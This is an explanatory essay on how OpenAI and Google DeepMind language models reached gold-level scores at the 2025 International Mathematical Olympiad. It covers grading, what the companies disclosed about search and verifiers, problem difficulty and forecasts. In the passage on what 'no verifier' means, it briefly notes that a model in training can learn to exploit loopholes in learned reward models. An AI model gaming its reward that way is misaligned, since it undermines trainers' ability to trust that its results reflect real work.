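# Gold-level olympiad proofs by language models without formal verifiers or explicit tree search, and what they show about search, planning and goals

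## What did the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad results consist of?

In July 2025, two experimental language models, one from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind, reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly world mathematics championship for school students. A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, having learned from a large amount of text which piece is likely to come next. Both models worked from the official problem statements and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, as human contestants do. Neither had a formal verifier, which is a program, such as the proof assistant Lean, that mechanically checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had come within one point of gold with systems that depended on formal languages.

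### The contest and its marking

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) began in Romania in 1959 and now draws teams of up to six students from more than 100 countries. Contestants sit two papers on consecutive days. Each paper has three problems and lasts four and a half hours, and each problem carries up to seven points, so the maximum is 42. The problems cover secondary-school topics (algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory), but they are hard. According to the IMO's *What is IMO?*, only a few of the 600 or so contestants solve all six problems in a given year, and sometimes only one or none does. The organisers usually intend problems 3 and 6, the last on each day, to be the hardest. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), contestants may bring writing and drawing instruments, but no books, calculators or computers.

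In the first problem of 2025, for example, a line in the plane is "sunny" if it is not parallel to either axis or to the line x + y = 0. For a given whole number n of at least 3, n different lines must together pass through every point (a, b) where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b ≤ n + 1. The task is to find every possible number of sunny lines among them. Small cases may suggest the answer, but full marks require a proof that the suggested numbers are possible for every n and that no others are.

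Because the proofs are written in prose, people have to mark them, through a procedure called coordination. Before the exam, the organisers draw up a marking scheme for each problem, with points for particular kinds of partial progress. The host's coordinators and the leaders of the contestant's team read each script separately, then meet to agree on a score. Disputes go to the problem's captain, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to a jury of all the team leaders. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, Evan Chen (vEnhance, 2025), a coordinator in both years, repeats a joke that coordination is an "organized fight" between leaders and coordinators, though he found it friendlier in practice. He also calls the 2025 marking scheme harsh, and says he had to fetch the problem captain several times to assure a leader that it really was that strict.

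About half the contestants receive medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so the cutoffs change each year with the difficulty of the papers. In 2025 gold required 35 points, and the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results* show that 72 of 630 contestants reached that score. A score of 35 usually meant five complete solutions and no points on the sixth problem. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) show that all three British gold medallists scored this way.

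### The two gold-level scores

Both models also received full marks on problems 1 to 5 and none on problem 6. Twenty-six students scored higher, five of them with a perfect 42, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025).

OpenAI announced its score first, on 19 July, three days after the second exam. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, reproduces OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei's announcement. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently, and OpenAI settled the scores only once all three agreed. Wei later said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that OpenAI had hired the graders from outside the company. OpenAI also published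 the raw proofs online, and Wei called their style "a little atrocious".

Google DeepMind followed on 21 July. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes a version of the company's Gemini model that wrote proofs from the official problem text within the contest's time limit. Willison noted that it too had no tools or internet access. This time the IMO's own coordinators marked the proofs, using the same criteria as for students. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score of 35 points and said that the graders had found the solutions clear and precise, and most of them easy to follow.

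The difference in graders matters somewhat. Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, discussed AI grading in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) in June 2025, before the contest. He wrote that a proper comparison with human scores needs the mark schemes used for human scripts. Those schemes are not public, so he thought that AI developers should have approached the organisers well in advance. Google DeepMind had such an arrangement and OpenAI did not. Still, a mark scheme matters most for partial solutions, where graders must decide how much credit to give an unfinished idea. OpenAI's total includes no partial credit, since it comes from five publicly available proofs that three medallists judged complete.

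Problem 6 was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column is left uncovered. OpenAI's model used a lot of computation on it and returned "No answer", whereas earlier models would probably have produced a plausible but false proof.

Google DeepMind noted at the foot of its announcement that the IMO had confirmed the submitted answers were complete and correct, but had not reviewed the system, the processes or the underlying model. Dolinar said of the AI results in general that the IMO could not validate the methods, including how much computing power the companies used, whether humans had stepped in, and whether the results were reproducible. The mathematician Emily Riehl quotes him in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*. The marks therefore establish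 that the proofs are right, but the information about how the models arrived at them comes from the companies themselves.

### The 2024 systems

Google DeepMind's 2024 attempt worked very differently. It used two programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal notation. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five students had solved. It solved neither combinatorics problem.

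Human experts had to translate the problems into formal language before either program could begin. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that AlphaProof needed two to three days of computation for each problem it solved. Several problems required finding an answer before proving it, and for these the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones and then attempted full proofs of the rest.

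AlphaProof pairs a neural network with a tree search, a separate program that extends partial proofs step by step and chooses which to pursue. In Lean, a proof consists of tactics, commands that each advance it by one logical step. At every point, Lean can show what the proof has established and which goals remain open. From this information, the network suggests promising tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will take. The search program runs those tactics in Lean, adds each resulting position to the tree as a new branch, and concentrates on the branches the network rates as closest to completion. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, all of them must be proved, and the rating depends on the part expected to take the most steps. When a branch fails, the search resumes from an earlier position. Lean also provides the goal test, which determines whether the search has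 succeeded. The search stops once no goals remain open and Lean accepts the whole proof.

The network's judgement came from reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when a reward signal scores them highly. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) explains that this signal is typically binary in theorem proving, because a proof either succeeds or fails. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to turn about a million ordinary problems into about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these, and the network learned from the outcomes that Lean had verified. For the hardest contest problems, the system generated variants of each problem and continued training on them, which took days of computation.

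As training progressed, AlphaProof needed much less search to reach the same success rate. The final network solved about 30% of a set of past IMO problems with only 300 simulated steps of search per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that rate even with vastly more search. The network had evidently learned to do some of what the search had been doing.

In 2025, a formal verifier was still one way to reach a gold-level score, but no longer the only way. The start-up Harmonic posted Lean proofs of five of that year's six problems, and *Aristotle* (2025) describes the company's system, which combines informal reasoning, proof search and Lean. ByteDance reached silver level with formal proofs of four problems.

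### Reasoning models

OpenAI tested a reasoning model on the 2025 problems. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The chain of thought is the text in which the model works on the problem, and it can contain a trial calculation, a remark that an approach has failed, or a fresh start. Each new piece of text depends on what the model has already written, so the chain serves as working memory. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known open reasoning model.

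Longer chains use more test-time compute, the computation used on a problem after training is finished. When the result came out, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that o1, the company's 2024 reasoning model, worked for seconds, its Deep Research product for minutes, and the IMO model for hours. Parallel sampling also uses more compute, by producing many independent attempts at the same problem. Descriptions of reasoning models sometimes confuse long chains with parallel sampling. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* presents reasoning models as generating and comparing several outcomes before choosing a final answer. The difference matters when judging whether a system searches, because a model can write one very long chain without comparing it to anything.

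### Three meanings of "no verifier"

The common summary of the 2025 results, that the models had no verifier, could mean three things, only one of which is clearly true.

It is very unlikely to mean that nothing checked the model's work during training, since reinforcement learning needs a reward and something has to compute it. For problems with a single correct answer, a simple rule can do this. *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT*, a review article, describes DeepSeek's use of such rules to reward accuracy and format, and contrasts them with learned reward models, whose loopholes a model in training can learn to exploit. But a proof several pages long can't be checked against an answer key. Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI told Scientific American that the project had involved "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers", which implies some kind of grader but doesn't identify it.

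It could also mean that nothing judged the attempts at test time, while the model was working on the contest problems. We can't tell from the final scores whether this was the case. Riehl points out that AI systems often generate several solutions, grade them themselves and submit the strongest, which she compares to letting a group of students work separately and then hand in only their best script. The grader may well be a learned verifier, a language model trained or prompted to decide whether a proof is correct, which, unlike Lean, can make mistakes.

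Or it could mean that the systems solved the contest problems without a formal verifier. This sense fits what both companies reported, and it is the real difference from AlphaProof, which relied on Lean both in training and during the contest.

### The connection with planning

The contest results bear on a debate about AI risk, in which one argument holds that solving hard problems requires consequentialist planning, meaning choosing actions by predicting which will lead to a preferred outcome. If so, any system good enough at hard problems will also be a planner, with any dangers that brings. AlphaProof closely fits this description, since it tries out steps and scores where they lead as it searches for a finished proof. The 2025 models outscored it by writing prose, with no visible machinery of this kind. Perhaps such problems never required planning, or perhaps the planning happened less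 visibly, in the chain of thought, the network or the choice among attempts. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Willison (2025) quoted that July, still counted long-term planning among the likely obstacles to autonomous research in mathematics, which suggests that he did not think a gold-level score had settled the question. A commenter in the online discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* doubted that the proofs were evidence about how such models would act in the real world. The commenter argued that proofs are in principle easy to check by machine, so training may simply have built something like a theorem-checker into the model.

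## What have OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed about their methods?

OpenAI explained its system mostly in interviews and social media posts. Google DeepMind published a short announcement, then a model card and papers on related models. Both companies named the general methods they used but did not disclose how they combined them. As a result, it is fairly clear that neither system used formal verifiers, tools or the internet, but much less clear how each got from a problem to a single proof.

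### OpenAI's account

Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown formed the core team. They told Sequoia Capital that the ideas had started to come together about six months earlier, that the final push took around two months, and that they had built on other OpenAI teams' work. Brown gave most of the credit to Wei, who had been developing a technique that some colleagues doubted.

The technique was a form of reinforcement learning for tasks that are hard to verify, such as writing proofs. The team got excited when the model began to improve on these tasks. Hsu didn't describe how the team graded the model's outputs on them, and press reports of a "universal verifier" at OpenAI don't establish how it was done. When Scientific American asked how the team had trained the model, Wei gave little more than the textbook definition of reinforcement learning.

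Late in the project, the team also let the model work much longer, on the scale of hours. Hsu said this brought surprising gains. After one slow run on an internal test set, Wei graded the results himself, and Hsu began to think gold might be possible.

Asked about the role of multi-agent systems, Brown told Sequoia Capital that the team had scaled up parallel compute as well as working time, "and so there's a multi-agent component to that". He said they probably couldn't say much about the exact techniques, but that these were general ones OpenAI had already used in other systems or planned to use. He contrasted them with the programs he had spent years building for poker and the board game Diplomacy, each of which could do only one thing.

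A "multi-agent component" could mean several things. Many copies of the model may have worked separately, with something picking the best proof. The copies may have shared partial results, or some may have written proofs while others criticised them. Some of these arrangements resemble a search much more closely than others. Brown's sentence doesn't fit the simplest account of the result, in which one model writes one long chain of thought and submits whatever it has at the end.

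*OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, wrote that the model had received "very little IMO-specific work" and had produced its proofs without any special evaluation framework. He also said that the same reinforcement learning system was used for OpenAI's new general-purpose agent and in OpenAI's narrow loss to a human in a programming contest that week. He probably meant that OpenAI had built nothing specially for the olympiad, which would still allow for general-purpose software that runs attempts in parallel. If "evaluation framework" covers any program that coordinates copies of a model, however, his account contradicts Brown's.

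"Very little" still allows for some, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* attributes to OpenAI the stronger claim that it hadn't trained the model specifically on olympiad tasks. However, that July Brown wrote that the team had collected, curated and trained on high-quality mathematical data, and Wei worked in a group called MathGen. "General-purpose" therefore seems to describe the methods better than the data.

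The same preference for generality explains why the team didn't use Lean. Brown said the IMO had invited OpenAI about two months beforehand to take part in a formal version of the contest, and OpenAI declined. He told Sequoia Capital that Lean is valuable to mathematicians but has limitations, and that OpenAI's priority was general reasoning. Wei said informal reasoning applies to much more of the world than people can formalise. Asked whether the result showed that informal verification could match or surpass formal verification, Brown said that wasn't the right takeaway, and Wei called the two "orthogonal". Brown expected a general model combined with a formal system to do better than the general model alone.

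### Google DeepMind's account

Luong and Lockhart attributed Google DeepMind's result partly to "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before answering. Jack Rae, a research scientist at the company, described parallel chains of thought "that can integrate with each other". TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025) gives the example of a model that tries a proof by contradiction alongside approaches based on Rolle's theorem and Newton's inequalities, then revises or merges them.

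Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind disclosed that the parallel attempts affect one another, but it didn't explain how. The model might use text from the other attempts while generating each one, or it might finish them all separately and then write a single proof from the drafts.

Luong and Lockhart also said the model was trained with new reinforcement learning techniques that could use more data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. They didn't say whether the theorem-proving data was prose or formal. AlphaProof's training had produced a huge number of Lean-verified proofs, and if some of those went into Gemini's training, then Lean helped shape the 2025 model even though it wasn't used in the exam.

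Google DeepMind also gave Gemini "access to a curated corpus of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems", but the wording leaves unclear whether the model could consult the solutions while it worked or had only learned from them beforehand. The announcement mentions the corpus in the same sentence as some general hints on approaching IMO problems, which the team added to the model's instructions. That suggests the model could consult the solutions. But the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) uses almost the same phrase under the heading "Training Dataset", which suggests the model only learned from them beforehand. The difference matters because human contestants may study past solutions but may not bring them into the exam.

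Google DeepMind prepared more specifically for the olympiad than OpenAI says it did. Luong and Lockhart thanked fifty experts for data and evaluations. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (November 2025), Luong, Hwang and colleagues released the benchmarks that they said had played a crucial role in the result. One has 400 problems with short answers. Another has 60 problems that require proofs, including 18 newly written by IMO medallists in the style of the contest. Human experts graded the proofs of many internal models, and the team later published 1,000 of these gradings. The team also built automatic graders by prompting Gemini 2.5 Pro. They present these graders as evaluation tools and don't say whether anything similar supplied the reward in training.

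Google's list of ingredients leaves out a lot, as a comparison with the version it released to subscribers in August 2025 shows. Google's Logan Kilpatrick first presented the released model as the gold medallist, then corrected himself and called it a faster variation (Willison, 2025). In the model card, Google DeepMind described the released model's training in nearly the same words as Luong and Lockhart had used for the gold model, including the theorem-proving data and the curated corpus. Yet the released model scored only 60.7% on the 2025 IMO problems, a bronze-level result, against 83% for the gold model. Luong and colleagues found a similar pattern on their own benchmark, where the gold model scored 89.0% on the easier proofs and the released model 83.8%, but the gap widened on the advanced set, to 65.7% against 37.6%.

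The gap between the two models is largest on hard problems. The disclosed training ingredients don't explain it, because both models had them. The obvious possible explanation is that the other model used more computation per problem, since Kilpatrick described the released model as faster. The hints or further training may also have contributed.

### What the companies have published since

The most informative later source on Google DeepMind's system is *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad et al., February 2026), a collection of research case studies. The researchers used an internal version of Deep Think and noted that similar models had reached gold at the IMO. They described parallel thinking as "exploring multiple proof branches simultaneously" and said that this approach aligns with earlier research on the effectiveness of tree-based search in mathematical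 reasoning. Four of them, Vincent Cohen-Addad, Lalit Jain, Jieming Mao and Vahab Mirrokni, are also on Luong and Lockhart's list of the IMO team, so the description comes partly from people who worked on the gold-medal system.

It still falls well short of describing a tree search like AlphaProof's, because Woodruff and colleagues mention exploring and combining but no separate search program or scoring of unfinished work. "Aligns with" is also a loose comparison. Even so, this description is the closest either company has come to calling its olympiad system a search.

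The same paper describes a long chain of verification calls, in which the model repeatedly checked its output. The researchers list this as something they had added, and Luong and Lockhart didn't mention it in 2025, so the olympiad system may not have had it. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes Aletheia, a research agent built on Deep Think, as an explicit loop that generates a solution, verifies it and corrects it, with Google Search and external tools for calculation. Google built Aletheia after the olympiad, so it isn't evidence of what ran in July 2025.

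OpenAI was unusually open about a later effort. In February 2026 it ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts, asked the model to expand or clarify some proofs after experts commented, and passed text between the model and ChatGPT for checking. For some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI thought that at least five of the proofs were probably correct, and acknowledged that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be. According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, the company later published a simple prompting strategy for generating such proofs automatically.

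OpenAI's accounts of bigger results contain less about method. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In the company's podcast episode *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, OpenAI researchers said the model had run in a general ChatGPT setup, where it could execute code and browse the web. The olympiad model could do neither. In August, OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and said that finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in total at its commercial rates. The model formalised the arguments in Lean only after it had found them. OpenAI also released the model's narration of its thinking for each solution, but didn't explain how the system had organised its attempts.

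### Stated, inferred and unknown

The table covers the systems of July 2025 only.

| | Stated | Can be inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI: general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, with very little olympiad-specific work. Google DeepMind: new reinforcement learning techniques, theorem-proving data. | Both companies trained on carefully chosen mathematics. Google DeepMind aimed more directly at the olympiad. | The algorithms, the amount of data, and whether any of it came from Lean. |
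| Reward | OpenAI: an ability to grade outputs that aren't single answers. Google DeepMind: automatic graders for its benchmarks. | A learned verifier probably supplied at least part of the reward in both cases. | What the graders looked for, how often they erred, and whether Google DeepMind's benchmark graders had any role in training. |
| Parallel work | OpenAI: parallel compute with a "multi-agent component". Google DeepMind: several solutions explored at once and combined. | Neither system relied on a single chain of thought. | The number of attempts, how they interacted, and whether anything scored unfinished ones. |
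| Selection of the answer | OpenAI: nothing specific. Google DeepMind: the model combines solutions before it answers. | Some procedure reduced many attempts to one proof per problem. | Whether that procedure voted, graded, merged or did something else. |
| Prompts | Both: the official problem statements. Google DeepMind: general hints as well. | Google DeepMind's hints were general advice, since the team wrote of "IMO problems" as a class. | The text of both sets of instructions. |
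| Tools | Both: no tools and no internet access. | No program checked the proofs formally during the exam. | Whether Gemini could consult its corpus of solutions while working. |

### What a score means when the format changes

In July 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao, an IMO gold medallist, explained on Mastodon why gaps like these make scores hard to interpret. He asked readers to imagine that the leader of a national team could change the rules for the six students. The leader might give them several days per problem, put them in a machine that speeds up time, rewrite the questions in an easier form, or hand out textbooks and proof assistants. The leader might also let the six work together and tell each other which approaches had failed, steer them away from hopeless approaches, submit only the best of their six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if no solution was good enough.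 Tao thought that students who might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of these changes. He added that he wouldn't comment on any self-reported AI result whose methods the developers hadn't disclosed in advance, and that he wasn't criticising one specific result.

Some of his changes clearly don't apply. Both models worked from the official wording without tools, so nobody had simplified the questions or given the models a proof assistant. The only possible exception is Gemini's corpus of solutions, which would count as a textbook if the model could consult it during the exam.

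Both systems met the limit of four and a half hours per session, but that limit doesn't cap how much work a system can do in parallel. A hundred copies running for a full session would do 450 hours of work, much like Tao's time machine. Neither company has said how many copies it ran.

Tao's point about teamwork applies to both systems. Gemini's parallel chains of thought can combine, much as the students in his example share partial progress, and OpenAI's "multi-agent component" may or may not work that way. As for help from the team leader, Gemini received general advice before it began, like the advice a coach gives students for years. OpenAI hasn't published its instructions. On the night of the exam, Hsu kept the OpenAI system stable while Wei read the model's partial progress as it appeared. They could have intervened, but nothing in their accounts suggests that they did, and Wei said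 the model had worked under the same rules as the human contestants.

How much selecting among attempts contributed is unknown, but some evidence suggests that it wasn't enough on its own. The Decoder reported that MathArena, a platform that evaluates models on mathematics contests, gave the 2025 problems to several public models and selected the best of 32 attempts. The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 13 of 42 points. Selection helps only if at least one attempt is good, so the gold-level systems needed either a better model or a more elaborate procedure.

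Unreported failure is a bigger concern with OpenAI's result than with Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI had made no arrangement with the organisers. If its model had scored 20 points, the public might never have heard about the attempt. Google DeepMind had agreed to official marking, though it isn't clear whether it could have withdrawn quietly. The possibility of unreported failures affects how much weight to give a success when several companies were trying, but it doesn't make the published proofs less correct.

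A good reply to Tao's warning is that these details matter more for comparing contestants than for judging capability. A medal won by running a hundred copies of a model isn't comparable with a student's, but a company can run that many whenever it likes, so what they achieve together is a real capability of the system. Most secondary-school students would still score close to zero with extra time, teammates and general hints. The reply would fail if the hints had contained the key ideas or if people had chosen among the proofs, but neither company has described doing either.

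Later results also make it possible to judge whether AI can do hard mathematics without the details of the July 2025 exam. In *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, Chen (2026) reported a perfect score for a Chinese company's model in July 2026. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-generated solutions, as Palazzolo reported in *How OpenAI Beat Math*.

The reply is much less help in deciding whether these systems search or plan, because that depends on details that both companies withheld. A system could earn 35 points by having a hundred copies each write one proof and a grader pick the best, or by the very different process of scoring half-finished proofs and repeatedly extending the promising ones.

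### Is "without explicit tree search" an established fact?

Both companies said directly that their systems worked without a formal verifier. The claim that they also worked without explicit tree search has weaker support. It is an inference from the absence of Lean, the plain prose of the proofs and the contrast with AlphaProof. Wei, Hsu and Brown didn't make this claim in their interviews, nor did Luong and Lockhart in their announcement.

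The inference that OpenAI did not use explicit tree search is reasonable. A tree search over proof steps needs a way to evaluate unfinished proofs, which Lean helped AlphaProof do. Without Lean, a learned verifier would have to evaluate them from prose, which is possible but harder. Brown's emphasis on general techniques and Tworek's remark that there was no special framework also make a purpose-built search program unlikely. They don't rule one out, though, since a general-purpose "multi-agent component" could keep and extend partial proofs.

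The description "without explicit tree search" is less well supported for Google DeepMind. Nothing the company has published shows that the gold-medal system had a separate search program like AlphaProof's. But members of its team have since written of "proof branches" and pointed to tree-based search as a precedent, so the absence of search can't be treated as something the company disclosed. Whether exploring and combining several solutions counts as search depends on the definition, which no disclosure by either company can settle.

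## How hard were the problems the models solved?

The five problems that both models solved in 2025 were easy to medium by olympiad standards, and the sixth was extremely hard. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that a contest with this mix of problems revealed little because the result fell between what AI could already do and what no system could do. Difficulty also matters for the question of planning, since a problem that can be solved with the first things a solver tries doesn't need much search.

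### The difficulty ratings

Epoch used ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. His scale rises in steps of five to a maximum of 50. Chen (2025) explains in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* that a 25 fits comfortably as the second or fifth problem of an IMO and is the lowest rating at which students on the top teams might struggle.

| Problem | Subject | Rating | Epoch's reading of the models' work |
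|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Used a lot of algebra in place of a geometric insight |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Ground through a long calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Took the same route as human solvers |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Took the same route as human solvers |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Took the same route as human solvers |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Didn't find the answer |

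An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Since 2000, only one other contest has had five or more problems rated 25 or below for difficulty, and only two other problems have been rated 50.

AI could already solve problems as hard as the first five. In May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the USAMO, the American national olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use, solved problem 3 of the IMO and earned substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5. Outside researchers soon reached gold on the 2025 problems with publicly available models. No 2025 problem had a rating between 25 and 50, so the contest couldn't show whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof, which had solved a problem rated 40 the year before.

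The weak point in this argument is that the ratings measure how hard people find a problem. Problem 1 has the lowest rating of the six, yet no public model solved it when the evaluation platform MathArena tested them. Problem 3 has the second-highest rating, and Evan Chen, blogging as vEnhance, pointed out that it was the only one any public model solved consistently. A high rating doesn't guarantee an insightful solution either. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 by applying the given property repeatedly, in effect doing a long case-by-case analysis. A human would first have proved some general facts about the function.

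The ratings are also one person's judgement. In *MOHS was a mistake* (2024), Evan Chen wrote that he had meant them to help beginners and coaches find practice problems, and that he regretted how students argued over them. Epoch calls the progress incremental, but *MathArena* (2025), the evaluation platform's own paper, reports that the public models scored below 40%, less than half of the gold-level score. Epoch attributes most of this gap to reliability, since the public models often had the right ideas but made small logical errors.

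### Problem 3: the obvious substitutions work

Problem 3 concerns functions f that turn each positive whole number into another. The condition is that f(a) must divide b^a − f(b)^f(a) for every choice of a and b. The task is to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) is never more than c × n, whichever such function one picks. The answer is 4. The solution that Evan Chen (2025) gives in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* has five steps:

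1. Set a and b both equal to n. Then f(n) divides n^n − f(n)^f(n). It obviously divides the second term, so it also divides n^n. Every prime factor of f(n) is therefore a prime factor of n.
2. Try primes. If f(q) is greater than 1 for a prime q, step 1 makes it a power of q. Setting a = q and b = n, and applying Fermat's little theorem, shows that q divides n − f(n). If infinitely many primes behave like this, n − f(n) must be zero, so f(n) = n for every n and the constant 1 is enough. Otherwise f(q) = 1 for all large primes q. For any odd prime p, choose such a q that doesn't leave remainder 1 when divided by p. Setting a = p and b = q then forces f(p) = 1 as well.
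3. Suppose an odd prime p divides f(n). Set a = n and b = p. Since f(p) = 1, p would have to divide p^n − 1, which is impossible. So f(n) is a power of 2.
4. Set a = n and b = 5. Since f(5) = 1, f(n) divides 5^n − 1. The largest power of 2 that divides 5^n − 1 is four times the largest power of 2 that divides n, so f(n) is at most 4n.
5. Find a function that reaches this limit. Let f(n) be 1 for odd n, 16 for n = 4, and 2 for every other even n. This function meets the condition, and f(4) is exactly 4 × 4.

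The condition holds for every pair of numbers, so each substitution produces a true fact about f and leaves the solver free to try others. Equal values, primes and a small number like 5 are natural choices, and each one narrows down what f can be. The solver rarely has to abandon an approach and go back.

Step 2 takes the most care. Evan Chen, who marked this problem, saw students prove f(p) = 1 only for large primes. Others proposed a function with f(2) = 8, which step 1 rules out because f(2) must divide 4. Still, Chen solved the problem within an hour, though he normally feels lucky to solve a Problem 3 or 6 in four and a half hours. He concluded that it was far easier than the jury had expected.

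Epoch found that both models' proofs followed these steps with minor variations. Search helps most when many plausible moves lead nowhere, and this problem has few such moves. Solving it is therefore weak evidence both that a model can search well and that hard problems can be solved without search.

### Problem 1: algebra in place of a picture

In problem 1, n lines have to cover a triangular array with n points along each side, and a line is called sunny if it isn't parallel to any side.

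The human shortcut is to notice that when n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. The edge of the array contains 3(n − 1) points, and a line that doesn't run along a side covers at most two of them, so n such lines would cover at most 2n points, which is too few when n is at least 4. The solver can then remove that side and the line covering it, which leaves a smaller triangle and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this leaves a triangle of six points and three lines, where a quick check shows that the number of sunny lines can be 0, 1 or 3.

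The models proved the same reduction with paragraphs of algebra. Epoch suspects that the models can't picture how removing a side leaves a similar triangle, and needed extra thinking time to work around this. That's plausible, but a finished proof is limited evidence of how a model found it. Commenters under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* disagreed about the proofs. One thought that OpenAI's was very human and took the approach most people would, and that Google's was less intuitive but ended up much neater. Another doubted that Google's was much neater, but liked the lemma its model had proved along the way.

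### Problem 6: a hard answer to guess

Finding the answer to Problem 6, the tiling problem, is difficult, even without proving it. The correct answer is 2,112 tiles, but the natural approach uses 4,048. It leaves one diagonal of the grid uncovered and fills the rest of each row with strips, which takes two strips per row, except in the first and last rows, which need one each.

A 4 × 4 grid shows the trick. The uncovered squares are the second in the first row, the fourth in the second row, the first in the third row and the third in the fourth row. A 2 × 2 tile then fits in the centre, with four 1 × 2 tiles around it in a pinwheel. This takes five tiles, while leaving the diagonal uncovered would take six. The pattern extends to the full 2025 × 2025 grid because 2025 is 45 × 45. The interior holds 44 staggered rows of 44 square tiles, each measuring 45 × 45, and another 176 rectangles fill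 the edges.

Nothing in the problem suggests this arrangement, and a solver who finds it still has to prove that no other arrangement does better. zhangshaojia07 (2026), in *Notes on IMO 2025*, found the arrangement but got stuck on that proof until a post on a mathematics forum helped. Epoch had described the hardest olympiad problems as needing abstraction, creativity and many steps, and thought this one was very demanding in all three respects. A somewhat easier problem of the same kind would have been a much better test of the models.

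### Reliability

Epoch did see one real accomplishment in the gold medals, which showed that a language model could meet a strict human standard in a field where checking is hard, at least when the reasoning isn't too difficult. Mathematicians largely agree on what makes a prose proof valid. Each model could submit only one proof per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps.

The evidence for this is good but limited. The coordinator who wrote the perspective was sceptical of claims that coordinators had verified AI results, because company representatives had walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to assess proofs on the spot. But the proofs are public, and a commenter who read both models' solutions to problems 1, 4 and 5 expected them all to get full marks, even though OpenAI's proof of problem 4 was roundabout. The small number of problems is a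 bigger limitation. A system that gets such problems right 80% of the time would still solve five out of five about a third of the time. Both systems also did parallel work before submitting, so a single submission isn't the same as a single attempt.

### What forecasters expected

Just before the contest, Epoch gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, enough for bronze or silver, but only a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or 6 or find a notably creative solution. Two models then solved problem 3, though it was unusually easy for its position. Epoch had also warned beforehand that medals are an unreliable measure because the problems might happen to suit AI, so its argument in August was not just an excuse for a missed forecast.

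In a better-known forecast, the 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published the terms of a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold at an IMO from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. The stake was one "bit" of forecasting credit, because Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability. According to a later comment on the post, the prediction market on the bet resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result.

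Christiano had written that a win might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He would change his mind less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems, as happened in 2025. He had separately given AI a 4% chance of solving those. In the comments he explained that most of his probability of a gold came from the chance that at least one of four contests would have an easy paper. Epoch made a similar argument three years later.

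### The 2026 contest

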